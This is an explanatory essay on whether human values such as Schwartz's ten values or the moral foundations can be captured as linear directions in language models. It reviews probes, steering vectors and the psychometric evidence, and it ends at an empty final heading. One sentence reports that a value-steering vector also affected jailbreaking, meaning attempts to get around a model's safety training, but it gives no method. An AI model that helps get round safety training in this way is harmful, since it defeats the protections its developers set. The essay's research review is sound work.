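# Can human values be captured as a handful of linear directions in a language model?

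## What it would mean for values to be directions in a model

A large language model is a program that turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, then transforms that list step by step into a prediction of the next word. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists. Shifting the numbers along one direction turns the output from English to French, and shifting them along another turns "king" into "queen". Since 2025 several groups have looked for human values among these directions, usually by taking a short set of values from psychology, such as benevolence, power and tradition, and seeking one direction for each.

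The question matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. If a few directions captured what people value, a developer could measure a model's leanings with a few scores, adjust those leanings, and perhaps train a system to satisfy human values. These uses depend on several separate claims, and evidence for one is often only weak evidence for another.

### Two lists of values

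The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined basic values in 1992 as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and guide a person's life. He listed ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range of values into 19, for instance by splitting self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action. Both versions place the values on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart.

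Moral Foundations Theory, which dates from 2004, lists kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty, and a 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The list is narrower than Schwartz's, which also includes aims such as pleasure and success.

### Activations and directions

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that researchers often use for this work, the list has 3,584 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list, as it is updated from layer to layer, the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token itself, and each layer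 reads from it and adds its own result. A layer can therefore pass on information by adding a particular vector, and a later layer can recover it by measuring how far the sum extends along that vector. This is one reason to expect directions to matter.

A direction is a fixed vector *v* in the same space as the activations. If *v* has length 1, the score of an activation *h* on it is the weighted sum

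*h · v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two texts in which someone helps a neighbour have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3). Two texts in which the same person walks past have (0, −1) and (2, −3). The simplest way to find a "benevolence" direction is the difference-in-means vector:

*v* = average of *h* over texts with the property − average of *h* over texts without it

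The helping texts average (4, 2) and the others average (1, −2), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The helping texts score 2.6 and 5.4 along this vector, and the others score −0.8 and −1.2.

The vector depends on the comparison group as much as on the examples of the value. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compare scenarios about one moral foundation with scenarios about the others, or with breaches of ordinary social convention, and the two comparisons yield different vectors. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) give a model 26,334 real user queries and use a second model to sort the answers into those that express a given Schwartz value and those that do not.

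A linear probe is a classifier that learns its weights from labelled examples. It computes

*p* = σ(*w · h* + *b*)

where *w* is a vector of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −1, the probe gives the text at (3, 1) a probability of 0.83 of being benevolent and the text at (0, −1) a probability of 0.14. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, divide a trained probe's weights by their length and use the result as a value vector. They also show how a probe can go wrong. When they simply asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value "security", words such as "digital" and "financial" were frequent only in the positive examples, and a classifier trained on such texts finds a direction partly about online banking.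 Rewriting each positive text into a negative one with the same setting removed most of the mismatch.

Steering uses a direction to change what a model does. While the model runs, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. Adding 5 times (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (0, −1) gives (3, 3), and the score rises from −0.8 to 4.2. The arithmetic guarantees the higher score. Whether the model then writes anything more benevolent is a question for experiment.

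To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u · v* / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If universalism pointed along (4, 3), power along (−4, 3) and benevolence along (3, 4), benevolence would have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with universalism and 0 with power.

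These angles depend on how the activations are scaled. Suppose someone doubled the first number in every activation and halved the matching weight in the step that uses it. The model's predictions would stay the same, but benevolence would now be (6, 4) and power (−8, 3), with a cosine of about −0.58, so two values that had looked unrelated would now look opposed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that a model's last layer permits this kind of rescaling, so training alone does not settle which measure of angle is right. Elhage and colleagues describe a more limited freedom in the residual stream, which can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour or the angles between directions.

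The same rescaling changes a probe and a steering vector differently. The steering vector's first number doubles along with the activations, while the probe's first weight must halve to give the same scores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Turning one into the other, as Jin and colleagues do, requires an added assumption about geometry. The conversion may work well in practice, but a probe's success at reading a value does not guarantee that it will.

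Sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead of from a concept the researcher has chosen. They rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions, of which only a few are active at a time:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength in the text. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength made the model write about the bridge. Yu and colleagues break a broad direction like care into narrower parts by selecting the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to it.

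### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied a small network that stored one vector per word. They found that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", was very close to the vector for "queen". The same offset between word vectors seemed to represent the same relation wherever it occurred. The method correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies, where guessing would have got a small fraction of 1%.

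The modern hypothesis extends the idea from single words to high-level concepts in whole passages. Park and colleagues separate three meanings it can have:

- Subspace: pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, all differ along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

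They prove that the three agree under a suitable choice of geometry, and they test the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Of 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, 26 showed a common direction; the exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. In one test, they gave the model the prompt "Long live the" and added increasing amounts of the male-to-female vector. "Queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually fell out of the top five.

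Few of Schwartz's values have a counterpart as clear as "queen" is for "king". The opposite of tradition, for example, might be novelty, rebellion or indifference to custom. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. This brings the theory somewhat closer to the case of values.

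The 2023 proofs concern the last layer, just before the model picks a word, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out this mismatch and notes that many papers assume the hypothesis in order to justify their methods. It also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle, refute the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any failure can count as an exception. The survey recommends stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts. By that standard, a benevolence direction in one layer of one model is evidence about that layer and that model,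 and about benevolence as the chosen texts portray it.

### Six claims in one question

The question of whether a handful of linear directions can capture human values contains at least six claims:

1. Human values have few dimensions, so that a short list of scores summarises most of what people value.
2. A linear readout can recover each of those values from a model's activations.
3. The directions stand to one another as psychologists predict, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones apart.
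4. The directions cause behaviour, so that moving an activation along one changes what the model does in the expected way.
5. The values combine by addition, and each direction keeps its meaning from one context to the next.
6. A few directions suffice as a value target, the description of values that developers train, steer or select a system to satisfy.

Even if surveys showed that ten numbers describe people's values well, a model might not hold those numbers in a readable form. Lee and colleagues recount an example from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white in a small Othello model were only 62% to 75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. The model had the information all along, but encoded it by player rather than by color. A language model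 may likewise sort moral matters by distinctions that neither Schwartz nor the moral foundations theorists drew.

Good probes for all ten values would not show that the values form a circle. The probes could identify each value perfectly even if all ten directions were at right angles to one another, with benevolence no closer to universalism than to power. Chance alone would produce roughly this arrangement, because random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. The circle therefore needs separate evidence. Even if the directions for benevolence and universalism were close, the reason could be that texts about the two values share a good deal of vocabulary.

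Even a correct arrangement may have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers that always rise and fall together, but its later layers use only the first. A probe on the second number would be perfectly accurate, yet adding to that number would not change the model's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation from representation use, and stress that probing alone cannot establish use.

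Pushing along a loyalty direction might reliably make a model's advice more loyal, but loyalty may make an act better in a decent cause and worse in a criminal one. If so, a sum of separate scores that gives loyalty a fixed weight will misjudge one of the two cases. A direction can also change its meaning between settings. A direction extracted from texts about safe neighbourhoods might do something quite different in a conversation about passwords.

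Even if the directions added together cleanly and stayed the same in every context, they could still leave out a value. When Schwartz and colleagues refined the theory, their analyses suggested that health was a further value, one whose meaning may vary considerably between cultures, but their new list of 19 values does not include it. Such an omission does little harm in a questionnaire, but it matters more in a target that a powerful system pursues, because the system has no reason to protect what the target omits.

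Representing values as linear directions also doesn't limit them to a handful. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which a model can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even when each feature is a direction that a linear readout can recover. A model could hold thousands of value directions, including many beyond the ten Schwartz values that researchers have looked for.

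The six claims do not build strictly on one another. Steering can work with directions whose angles match no theory, and a short list of values could serve as a target even if no model stored it linearly. Some researchers also use models to draw conclusions about people. Yu and colleagues find separate directions for the five foundations, and take this as support for the view that human morality has several distinct parts, against the rival view that it all comes down to harm. This inference is weak because a model trained on human writing will separate care from sanctity if people write about them in different words, even if human psychology does not separate them.

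### Representing, expressing and being guided by a value

A model represents a value when its activations carry information about that value. Any model that can follow a novel must represent power as a value, since otherwise it could not keep track of what the villain wants. A high score on a power direction may therefore mean only that the text is about someone who wants power.

Han and colleagues distinguish two ways a model's output can express a value. Expression is intrinsic when the model answers without special instructions, and prompted when it is given an instruction such as "You value Stimulation", with a definition attached. For the same value, the intrinsic and prompted vectors have positive cosine similarity at every layer, so they share something. The researchers isolated what was unique to each vector by subtracting its projection onto the other. The part unique to prompted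 expression strengthened instruction-following in general, so a "benevolence" vector built from prompted answers is partly a vector for following instructions. The effects appeared even in translation and in jailbreaking, where a user tries to bypass a model's safety training.

Being guided by a value is more than either, and it fits Schwartz's definition of a value as a goal that holds across situations and shapes choices. A model guided by honesty would report its own mistake even when nobody had mentioned honesty and the report made its work look worse. Yu and colleagues frame their study as a test of whether models have an internal moral structure or engage in "moral mimicry", and they read their results as evidence of structure. But a good mimic would also need structure, because to imitate a devout grandmother and a libertarian student, a model must represent what each of them cares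 about. Steering along those representations would shift its answers whether or not any of the values were its own.

Much of the research measures the values a model expresses in writing. Han and colleagues score answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and replies to written dilemmas, while Jin and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge whether a reply puts the chosen value first. What a model writes about a choice may differ from what it does when the value conflicts with a task it has to finish.

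## How many dimensions human values have in people

Psychologists use questionnaires to test whether human values have few dimensions. They ask many people to rate many statements, then look for ratings that rise and fall together. If people who value obedience also tend to value tradition and social order, one score can stand in for all three. The number of dimensions is roughly the number of scores needed to summarise everyone's answers.

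### From ratings to a circle

In the 1970s the psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank 18 ultimate goals and 18 ways of behaving. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (2025) recounts how Schwartz started from this survey and then studied how the values relate to one another. His first questionnaire, in 1992, had people rate abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so he replaced the abstract values with short descriptions of people. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) describes the current version. Respondents read 57 one-sentence descriptions, such as one of a person who finds it important to look after the people close to them, and rate each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").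 Three descriptions measure each of 19 values.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers often centre the answers by subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings. Suppose Ann rates benevolence 6, tradition 5 and power 4, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Ann's average is 5 and Ben's is 3, so after centring both have the scores 1, 0 and −1, and their priorities look identical. If Ann really cares more than Ben about all three, centring removes that difference.

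Centring also creates some of the apparent conflict between values. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value must be offset by lower scores on others. With ten equally variable values, this alone makes the average correlation between two values −0.11. The circle does not depend on this effect, because Schwartz and colleagues found it in uncentred answers.

Multidimensional scaling turns correlations between questionnaire items into a map. A program places each item as a point on a flat surface, then moves the points until items with strongly correlated ratings lie close together and the others lie farther apart. Schwartz and colleagues used it to map 48 items from the answers of about 3,250 people in nine countries. The items for each value fell into their own region, except that humility shared a region with one form of conformity. The regions formed a ring,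 with compatible values side by side.

A simple model shows why a ring might appear. Imagine that two independent traits, *x* and *y*, vary equally in the population and determine all of a person's value scores. Each value *i* mixes the two traits in proportions set by an angle θᵢ:

scoreᵢ = *x* cos θᵢ + *y* sin θᵢ

The correlation between values *i* and *j* is then cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Values 30 degrees apart correlate at 0.87, values 90 degrees apart at 0, and opposite values at −1. If people's values followed this pattern exactly, two numbers per person would determine all of that person's value scores.

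People's answers do not fit a model this simple. With 19 values on a circle, at least two neighbours must lie within 19 degrees of each other, and under the model they would correlate at about 0.95. In the 2012 data no two values correlated above 0.80, even after correction for measurement error. The two axes therefore summarise how values relate, but much of a person's profile cannot be predicted from their position on those axes.

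Schwartz usually draws one axis from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Schwartz and Cieciuch list two other axes for the same circle, personal versus social focus and growth versus self-protection. The data support a two-dimensional map with the values in a certain order, but they don't show that any particular pair of axes is the basic one.

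### Two values or nineteen

Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, where each shade blends into the next. In 1992 he called his division of it into ten values "arbitrary", and researchers have since divided it into as few as two values and as many as 19.

Measuring the parts of a value separately can reveal differences that a single score hides. In an Italian sample that answered an earlier questionnaire, universalism overall correlated with age at only 0.09. Schwartz and colleagues then measured its three parts in a similar sample. Older Italians tended to give more weight to concern for nature (a correlation of 0.26 with age) and to equality and justice (0.17), but less to tolerance of people unlike themselves (−0.13).

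To check that people distinguish all 19 values, the researchers used factor analysis, which explains many ratings by a smaller number of unobserved scores. It models the rating that person *p* gives to item *i* as

*x*ₚᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢ₁*f*ₚ₁ + λᵢ₂*f*ₚ₂ + … + *e*ₚᵢ

where μᵢ is the average rating of the item, each *f* is the person's score on one factor, each λ (a "loading") is the strength of the link between the item and that factor, and *e* is whatever remains. In the confirmatory version of the method, researchers decide in advance how many factors there are and which items belong to each. They then measure how well the model reproduces the correlations in the data. A common measure of fit runs from 0 to 1, with 0.90 as the customary minimum. The model with 19 values and all 57 items reached 0.869. After Schwartz and colleagues dropped nine items, it reached 0.915 in one set of samples and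 0.892 in another.

These figures make 19 values a reasonable description, but the researchers chose the number 19 beforehand, and the test does not rule out a longer list. A shorter questionnaire can also distinguish fewer values. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey separates only seven of the original ten.

The evidence that the circle holds across countries is strong by the standards of psychology. In a 2022 study, Schwartz and Cieciuch gathered answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions of a questionnaire. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. Across the groups, the values fell in exactly the order that the theory predicts. But in 2012, benevolence and universalism had appeared in the reverse of their expected order in all 15 samples. The later version of the theory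 places benevolence next to self-direction, as in those samples, so the 2022 study confirms a revised order on new people.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, recovered the 19 values and the four broad groups from 9,590 Chinese respondents. Strack and Dobewall, in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries Still Remains an Ellipse*, analysed 98 samples from 33 countries and found a looser fit in the less developed countries, where the circle was stretched. In the two-trait model above, a stretched circle appears when people differ more along one axis than along the other. It is still consistent with Schwartz's theory, which fixes only the order of the values and not the distances between them. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, nevertheless assume equal distances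 when they look for the circle inside language models.

### Five moral foundations or six

The evidence for Moral Foundations Theory has been weaker. Its original questionnaire had 30 items for five foundations. A five-factor model fitted the answers better than models with one or two factors, but its fit was well below the usual standard in many countries. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the models earlier researchers had proposed and found that none fitted adequately. They built a new model that fitted adequately, and replicated it. Their five studies had 11,496 participants in total.

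Researchers also disagree about whether the five factors hold across cultures. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, found the same structure in 30 societies with a 20-item version of the questionnaire. Another analysis of a 20-item version, across 27 countries, found that the structure varied too much between countries to compare their scores. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), agree with critics of the old questionnaire. They object that the 30-society result depends on sorting all societies into two groups, Western and non-Western, when societies differ by degree.

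They responded with a new questionnaire and a revised theory. They wrote 116 items, tested them in five countries and reduced them in stages, ending with 36 after a survey of 3,902 people in 19 further nations. The main change was to split fairness into equality, such as the idea that society would be better if everyone earned about the same, and proportionality, such as the idea that people who work harder should have more money. If fairness were one concern, people who scored high on equality would usually score high on proportionality too, and a single score could cover both. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.21 across the 19 nations, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium, where they were almost unrelated, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

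The six foundations fit better than the old five, though not perfectly. The measure of fit was 0.979 when any item could load on any factor, but fell to 0.896 when the researchers tied each item to its own foundation and tested all 19 nations together. A few items load only weakly on their intended foundation. The statement that the human body is like a temple, meant to measure purity, loaded 0.21 on purity and 0.37 on authority. Purity scores are also hard to compare between nations, because people in Argentina and Egypt, for example, may answer some purity items differently even if they have the same level of concern. By the test that Atari and colleagues used, the other five foundations can be compared between nations.

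The larger groupings vary more than the foundations themselves. Earlier American research had found two clusters, an "individualizing" one of care and fairness and a "binding" one of loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues found a single cluster in 16 of their 19 nations. Ireland and New Zealand had two clusters much like the American ones, while in Peru equality grouped with purity. Some of the single clusters may come from the way people answer surveys. Each foundation score is a plain average of six ratings, so a habit of giving high ratings would raise all six scores together. Research on Schwartz's values removes the effect of this habit by centring.

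The two theories also measure some of the same differences between people. In another study, authority scores correlated at 0.76 with ratings of Schwartz items about tradition, obedience, social order and respect. Adding the six foundations to Schwartz's ten values therefore gives fewer than sixteen separate dimensions.

### Seven kinds of cooperation, or only harm

Oliver Curry and others derive a different list from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people do. They argue that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and that each kind of problem produces its own moral domain. For example, fairness lets people divide a disputed resource without a fight, and reciprocity lets them trade favours over time. The seven domains are family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. In four studies, their questionnaire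 data supported seven factors.

Curry's list and the moral foundations both include group loyalty, deference and fairness, but only Curry's lists family and property separately. It leaves out purity, which Atari and colleagues consider a flaw because purity matters most outside the West. Their own list may also grow, with liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as candidates. In 2013, some of the same theorists wrote that there might be 74 foundations, or 27, or only five, but "certainly more than one".

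Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see it as harmful, with someone causing damage and someone vulnerable suffering it. On this view, disloyalty and impurity are kinds of harm that some people perceive and others do not, rather than separate moral concerns. The original moral foundations questionnaire included an item meant to distinguish concern about purity from concern about harm, which says that disgusting acts are wrong "even if no one is harmed". Agreement with it looks like evidence that purity is a separate concern, but Schein and Gray can reply that people who agree may still sense a victim, such as the community or the soul of the person who commits the act.

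Factor analysis cannot settle this dispute. Suppose every moral judgment came from perceived harm, but people differed in whom they saw as victims. Some would see harm to the nation in flag-burning, and others would see harm to the poor in low taxes. Answers about the nation would then rise and fall together, separately from answers about poverty, and the analysis would yield two factors even though a single process had produced every answer. Both accounts could be right, because Schein and Gray's one dimension concerns what makes an act seem wrong, while the six foundations concern how people's answers differ.

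### What the scores predict

If a few scores captured most of what matters to people, they should also predict much else about them. Schwartz and colleagues asked participants whether it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money. Six of the original ten values explained 14.3% of the variance in the answers, and six of the narrower values explained 16.5%. Valuing wealth was the strongest predictor. Even using the narrower values reduces the typical error in predicting a person's answer by only about 9%, compared with guessing the average for everyone. For a question about equal rights for homosexual couples, the original values and gender together explained 13% of the variance.

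Atari and colleagues found that the new moral foundations questionnaire explained an average of 37% of the variance in 30 outcomes, including political orientation, religiosity and empathy, compared with 30% for the old one. Some of this success comes from the questionnaire and the outcome measures asking about similar things. Loyalty scores, for instance, had a correlation of 0.78 with a scale of group loyalty, and purity scores had one of 0.72 with religiosity.

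Both studies measured these outcomes by asking participants further questions in the same survey, not by observing their behaviour. Other researchers have linked the older moral foundations scores to voting and charitable giving, so the scores do have some relation to what people do. But values that explain about a sixth of the variance in an opinion about money are unlikely to determine how someone will act in a particular situation, where habit, cost and other people's expectations also matter.

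### Shared values disappear from the analysis

All these dimensions describe differences between people. Factor analysis works on variances and correlations, and an item on which everyone agrees has neither. Take four people who rate four items from 1 to 6:

| Item | Eva | Femi | Gus | Hana | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping traditions | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| Obeying rules | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
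| Trying new things | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| Not torturing children | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The items about traditions and rules correlate at 0.88, and each correlates at −0.94 with the item about new things. One factor, running from conservation to openness, summarises these three items well, with Eva and Femi at one end and Gus and Hana at the other. The torture item is excluded because its correlations are undefined: calculating them would require dividing zero by zero.

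Yet it is the only item that all four people give the highest possible rating. Someone who knew only their factor scores could predict who would prefer a traditional town and who would prefer a new one, but not that all four would refuse to live in a town that tortured children.

Centring the answers first would not solve the problem. The torture item would then vary, with scores of 1.25 for Eva and 2.5 for Gus, but only because they answered the other three items differently.

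Real questionnaires show a milder form of this. Schwartz and colleagues measured 19 values on a six-point scale. Caring for people close to oneself had the highest average, 5.41, and the smallest standard deviation, 0.60. Power over resources averaged 3.05, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The most strongly held value therefore had about a quarter of the variance of one that people cared about much less. It still formed a factor because correlations rescale every item to the same spread, but an item with no spread can't be rescaled this way.

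Questionnaire designers also tend to remove such items. In the first study for the new moral foundations questionnaire, Atari and colleagues considered discarding any item that nearly everyone rated very high or very low. This makes sense because an item that everyone endorses doesn't help measure how people differ. But it makes the questionnaire a less complete list of what people value, especially for the values they agree on most.

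Factor analysis subtracts the averages, μ, before it looks for factors, so the factors leave out whatever people share. Much of what people value may be in those averages. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models' answers with human ones, notes that people in different cultures tend to put the same values near the top. Two or ten factors may be enough to describe how people depart from the averages, but describing the averages takes a separate number for every item.

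The remainder, *e*, can hold real values too. If few people share a value, such as a devotion to chess or to a particular river, it will not form a factor, however much it shapes someone's life. A factor also leaves out much of what its own items measure. One item for freedom of thought had a loading of 0.38 in the 2012 data, so the factor accounted for about 15% of the variance in its ratings.

A factor also can't appear unless the questionnaire has items about it. The 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire had none about "face", the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, so no analysis of its answers could have found that value. When Schwartz and colleagues wrote three items about face, it appeared as a distinct value on the circle, between power and security.

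## Reading values from a model with linear probes

A linear probe can recover a value from a language model only if a flat boundary in activation space separates texts that express the value from texts that don't. Several groups report finding such boundaries for moral foundations, ethical theories and everyday values such as curiosity. But their accuracies range from little better than a coin toss to 100%, and the highest figures come from the easiest tests.

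### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest test, on seven models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and about 200 on breaches of ordinary convention. At every layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector for each foundation against the breaches of convention. They then ran the models on a separate set of Reddit posts, which people had labelled by foundation, and scored each post along each vector.

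At the best layer, posts about a foundation scored higher on average than the comparison posts in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. The gaps are small, although Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable". One of their measures, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The lowest of the 35 values is just above 0.55. The median across models was 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest foundation, and 0.61 for authority, the strongest. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.66.

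For loyalty, the typical gap between the two groups of posts was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible cut-off would sort about 55% of posts correctly. A difference this small would show up in an average over thousands of posts, but nobody could use it to tell whether a single post was about loyalty.

The choice of layer also inflates these numbers. For each model and foundation, the researchers reported the layer that best separated the same Reddit posts, after excluding layers where posts about the foundation scored lower than the comparison posts. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and testing it on the other half would have been fairer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were reversed at a third of the layers. A vector that reverses in this way is probably picking up something besides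 the foundation, such as a difference in topic or style.

The test measures whether one vector works for both the vignettes and Reddit posts, and the vector transfers only weakly. These results don't show that moral foundations are hard to read linearly. The vignettes average about 13 words and have a uniform style, unlike the posts, and a probe trained on the posts themselves would probably do better. But transfer is the more relevant question for anyone who wants a general measure of a model's values.

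Instruction tuning had uneven effects. Separation rose by 0.35 standard deviations for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but it fell for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Part of that decline may come from making the comparison at the layer that worked best for the base model. Tuning also made the directions more stable in the Llama models, where the share of reversed layers fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model. Larger models did not reliably have more stable directions, and the two larger Qwen2.5 models had less stable ones than the smallest. Base models already separate the foundations, so instruction tuning does not create the distinction, but it changes it enough that a direction tested in one version of a model needs testing again in the other.

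### From abstract descriptions to concrete events

A useful value direction should connect the idea of a value with examples of it. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using ten values that overlap only partly with Schwartz's: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

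For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o rated every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The probe learned to predict these ratings from the activation *h* at each word:

score = max(0, *w · h* + *b*)

The researchers trained the probe on 90% of the explanations and kept the layer where it best predicted the ratings for the remaining 10%. They then applied it, without retraining, to narratives about concrete events and to written reasoning about decisions. In one example, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. A curiosity probe should respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" does not appear.

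In all six models, each probe gave higher average scores to texts about its own value than to texts about the other nine, whether the texts were event narratives, reasoning or new abstract descriptions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the event narratives for relevance to each value, and their ratings agreed closely with the probes' scores.

This is better evidence than a high score on more abstract descriptions, because the events come partly from Wikipedia, Quora and news articles and don't have to name the value. The probe must also distinguish the value from nine others, so one that responded to any value-laden text would fail. But the values involve very different subjects. Texts about patriotism mention nations, texts about satiety mention food, and texts about rest mention sleep, so a program that only tracked which words tend to occur together might also pass.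 A harder test would require the probe to distinguish curiosity from courage in texts with the same setting, such as an attic.

The training texts also make the task easier, because GPT-4o was told to name the value in every sentence about it. For the decision test, models were told to favour a particular value when writing the reasoning, so the reasoning may well discuss that value openly. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, so the probes learned to find what GPT-4o associates with each value. Three other models agreed with GPT-4o, which suggests that these associations are common among models. Ratings by people would show whether people share them too.

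### Why 64 examples are easy to separate

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports much higher accuracies. The study trained a probe for each of six moral foundations (the usual five and liberty) on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs, each with a moral and a neutral sentence matched for length, structure and topic. On new pairs, the probes at the first layer were already 94% to 100% accurate.

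The activations in this model have 2,048 entries, and a probe with so many weights can separate 64 examples however anyone labels them. Write *y*ᵢ = 1 for a moral sentence and *y*ᵢ = −1 for a neutral one. A perfect split exists if some *w* and *b* satisfy

*w · h*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ for every sentence *i*

This gives 64 equations with 2,049 unknowns. Unless some of the activations are combinations of others, a solution exists for any choice of labels. Someone could label the sentences by tossing a coin and still find a plane that separates the heads from the tails.

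A straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points do not lie in a row. With four points it can fail, for instance when opposite corners of a square belong to the same group. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate up to 2,049 points in general position, and it can separate 4,098 such points with random labels half the time.

Accuracy on the training texts therefore does not show whether a model encodes a value. The coin-toss probe would be right only about half the time on new sentences, so only accuracy on held-out texts can count as evidence. Reblitz-Richardson held out only eight pairs for each foundation, or 16 sentences. Each sentence changes the accuracy by 6.25 percentage points, and a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

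Picking the best of many layers further inflates scores on such small tests. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied the same kind of probe to the model before any training, when its weights were still random. The best of its 16 layers scored between 62.5% and 75% on 16 sentences, depending on the foundation, and 75% would look respectable in a trained model. Some of this accuracy may be real, because even a random network passes along information about which words it received, but none of it reflects anything the model learned.

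Small samples also leave the direction uncertain, since many different planes split the same 64 points. Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-in-means vectors in the 7-billion-parameter version from a separate set of vignettes. Each had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the vector for the same foundation from the original sentences, so two vectors for "care" pointed in largely different directions. That is still more similarity than chance would usually produce, and the new vectors are noisy because the second set had only five vignettes per foundation.

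### Telling moral content from moral words

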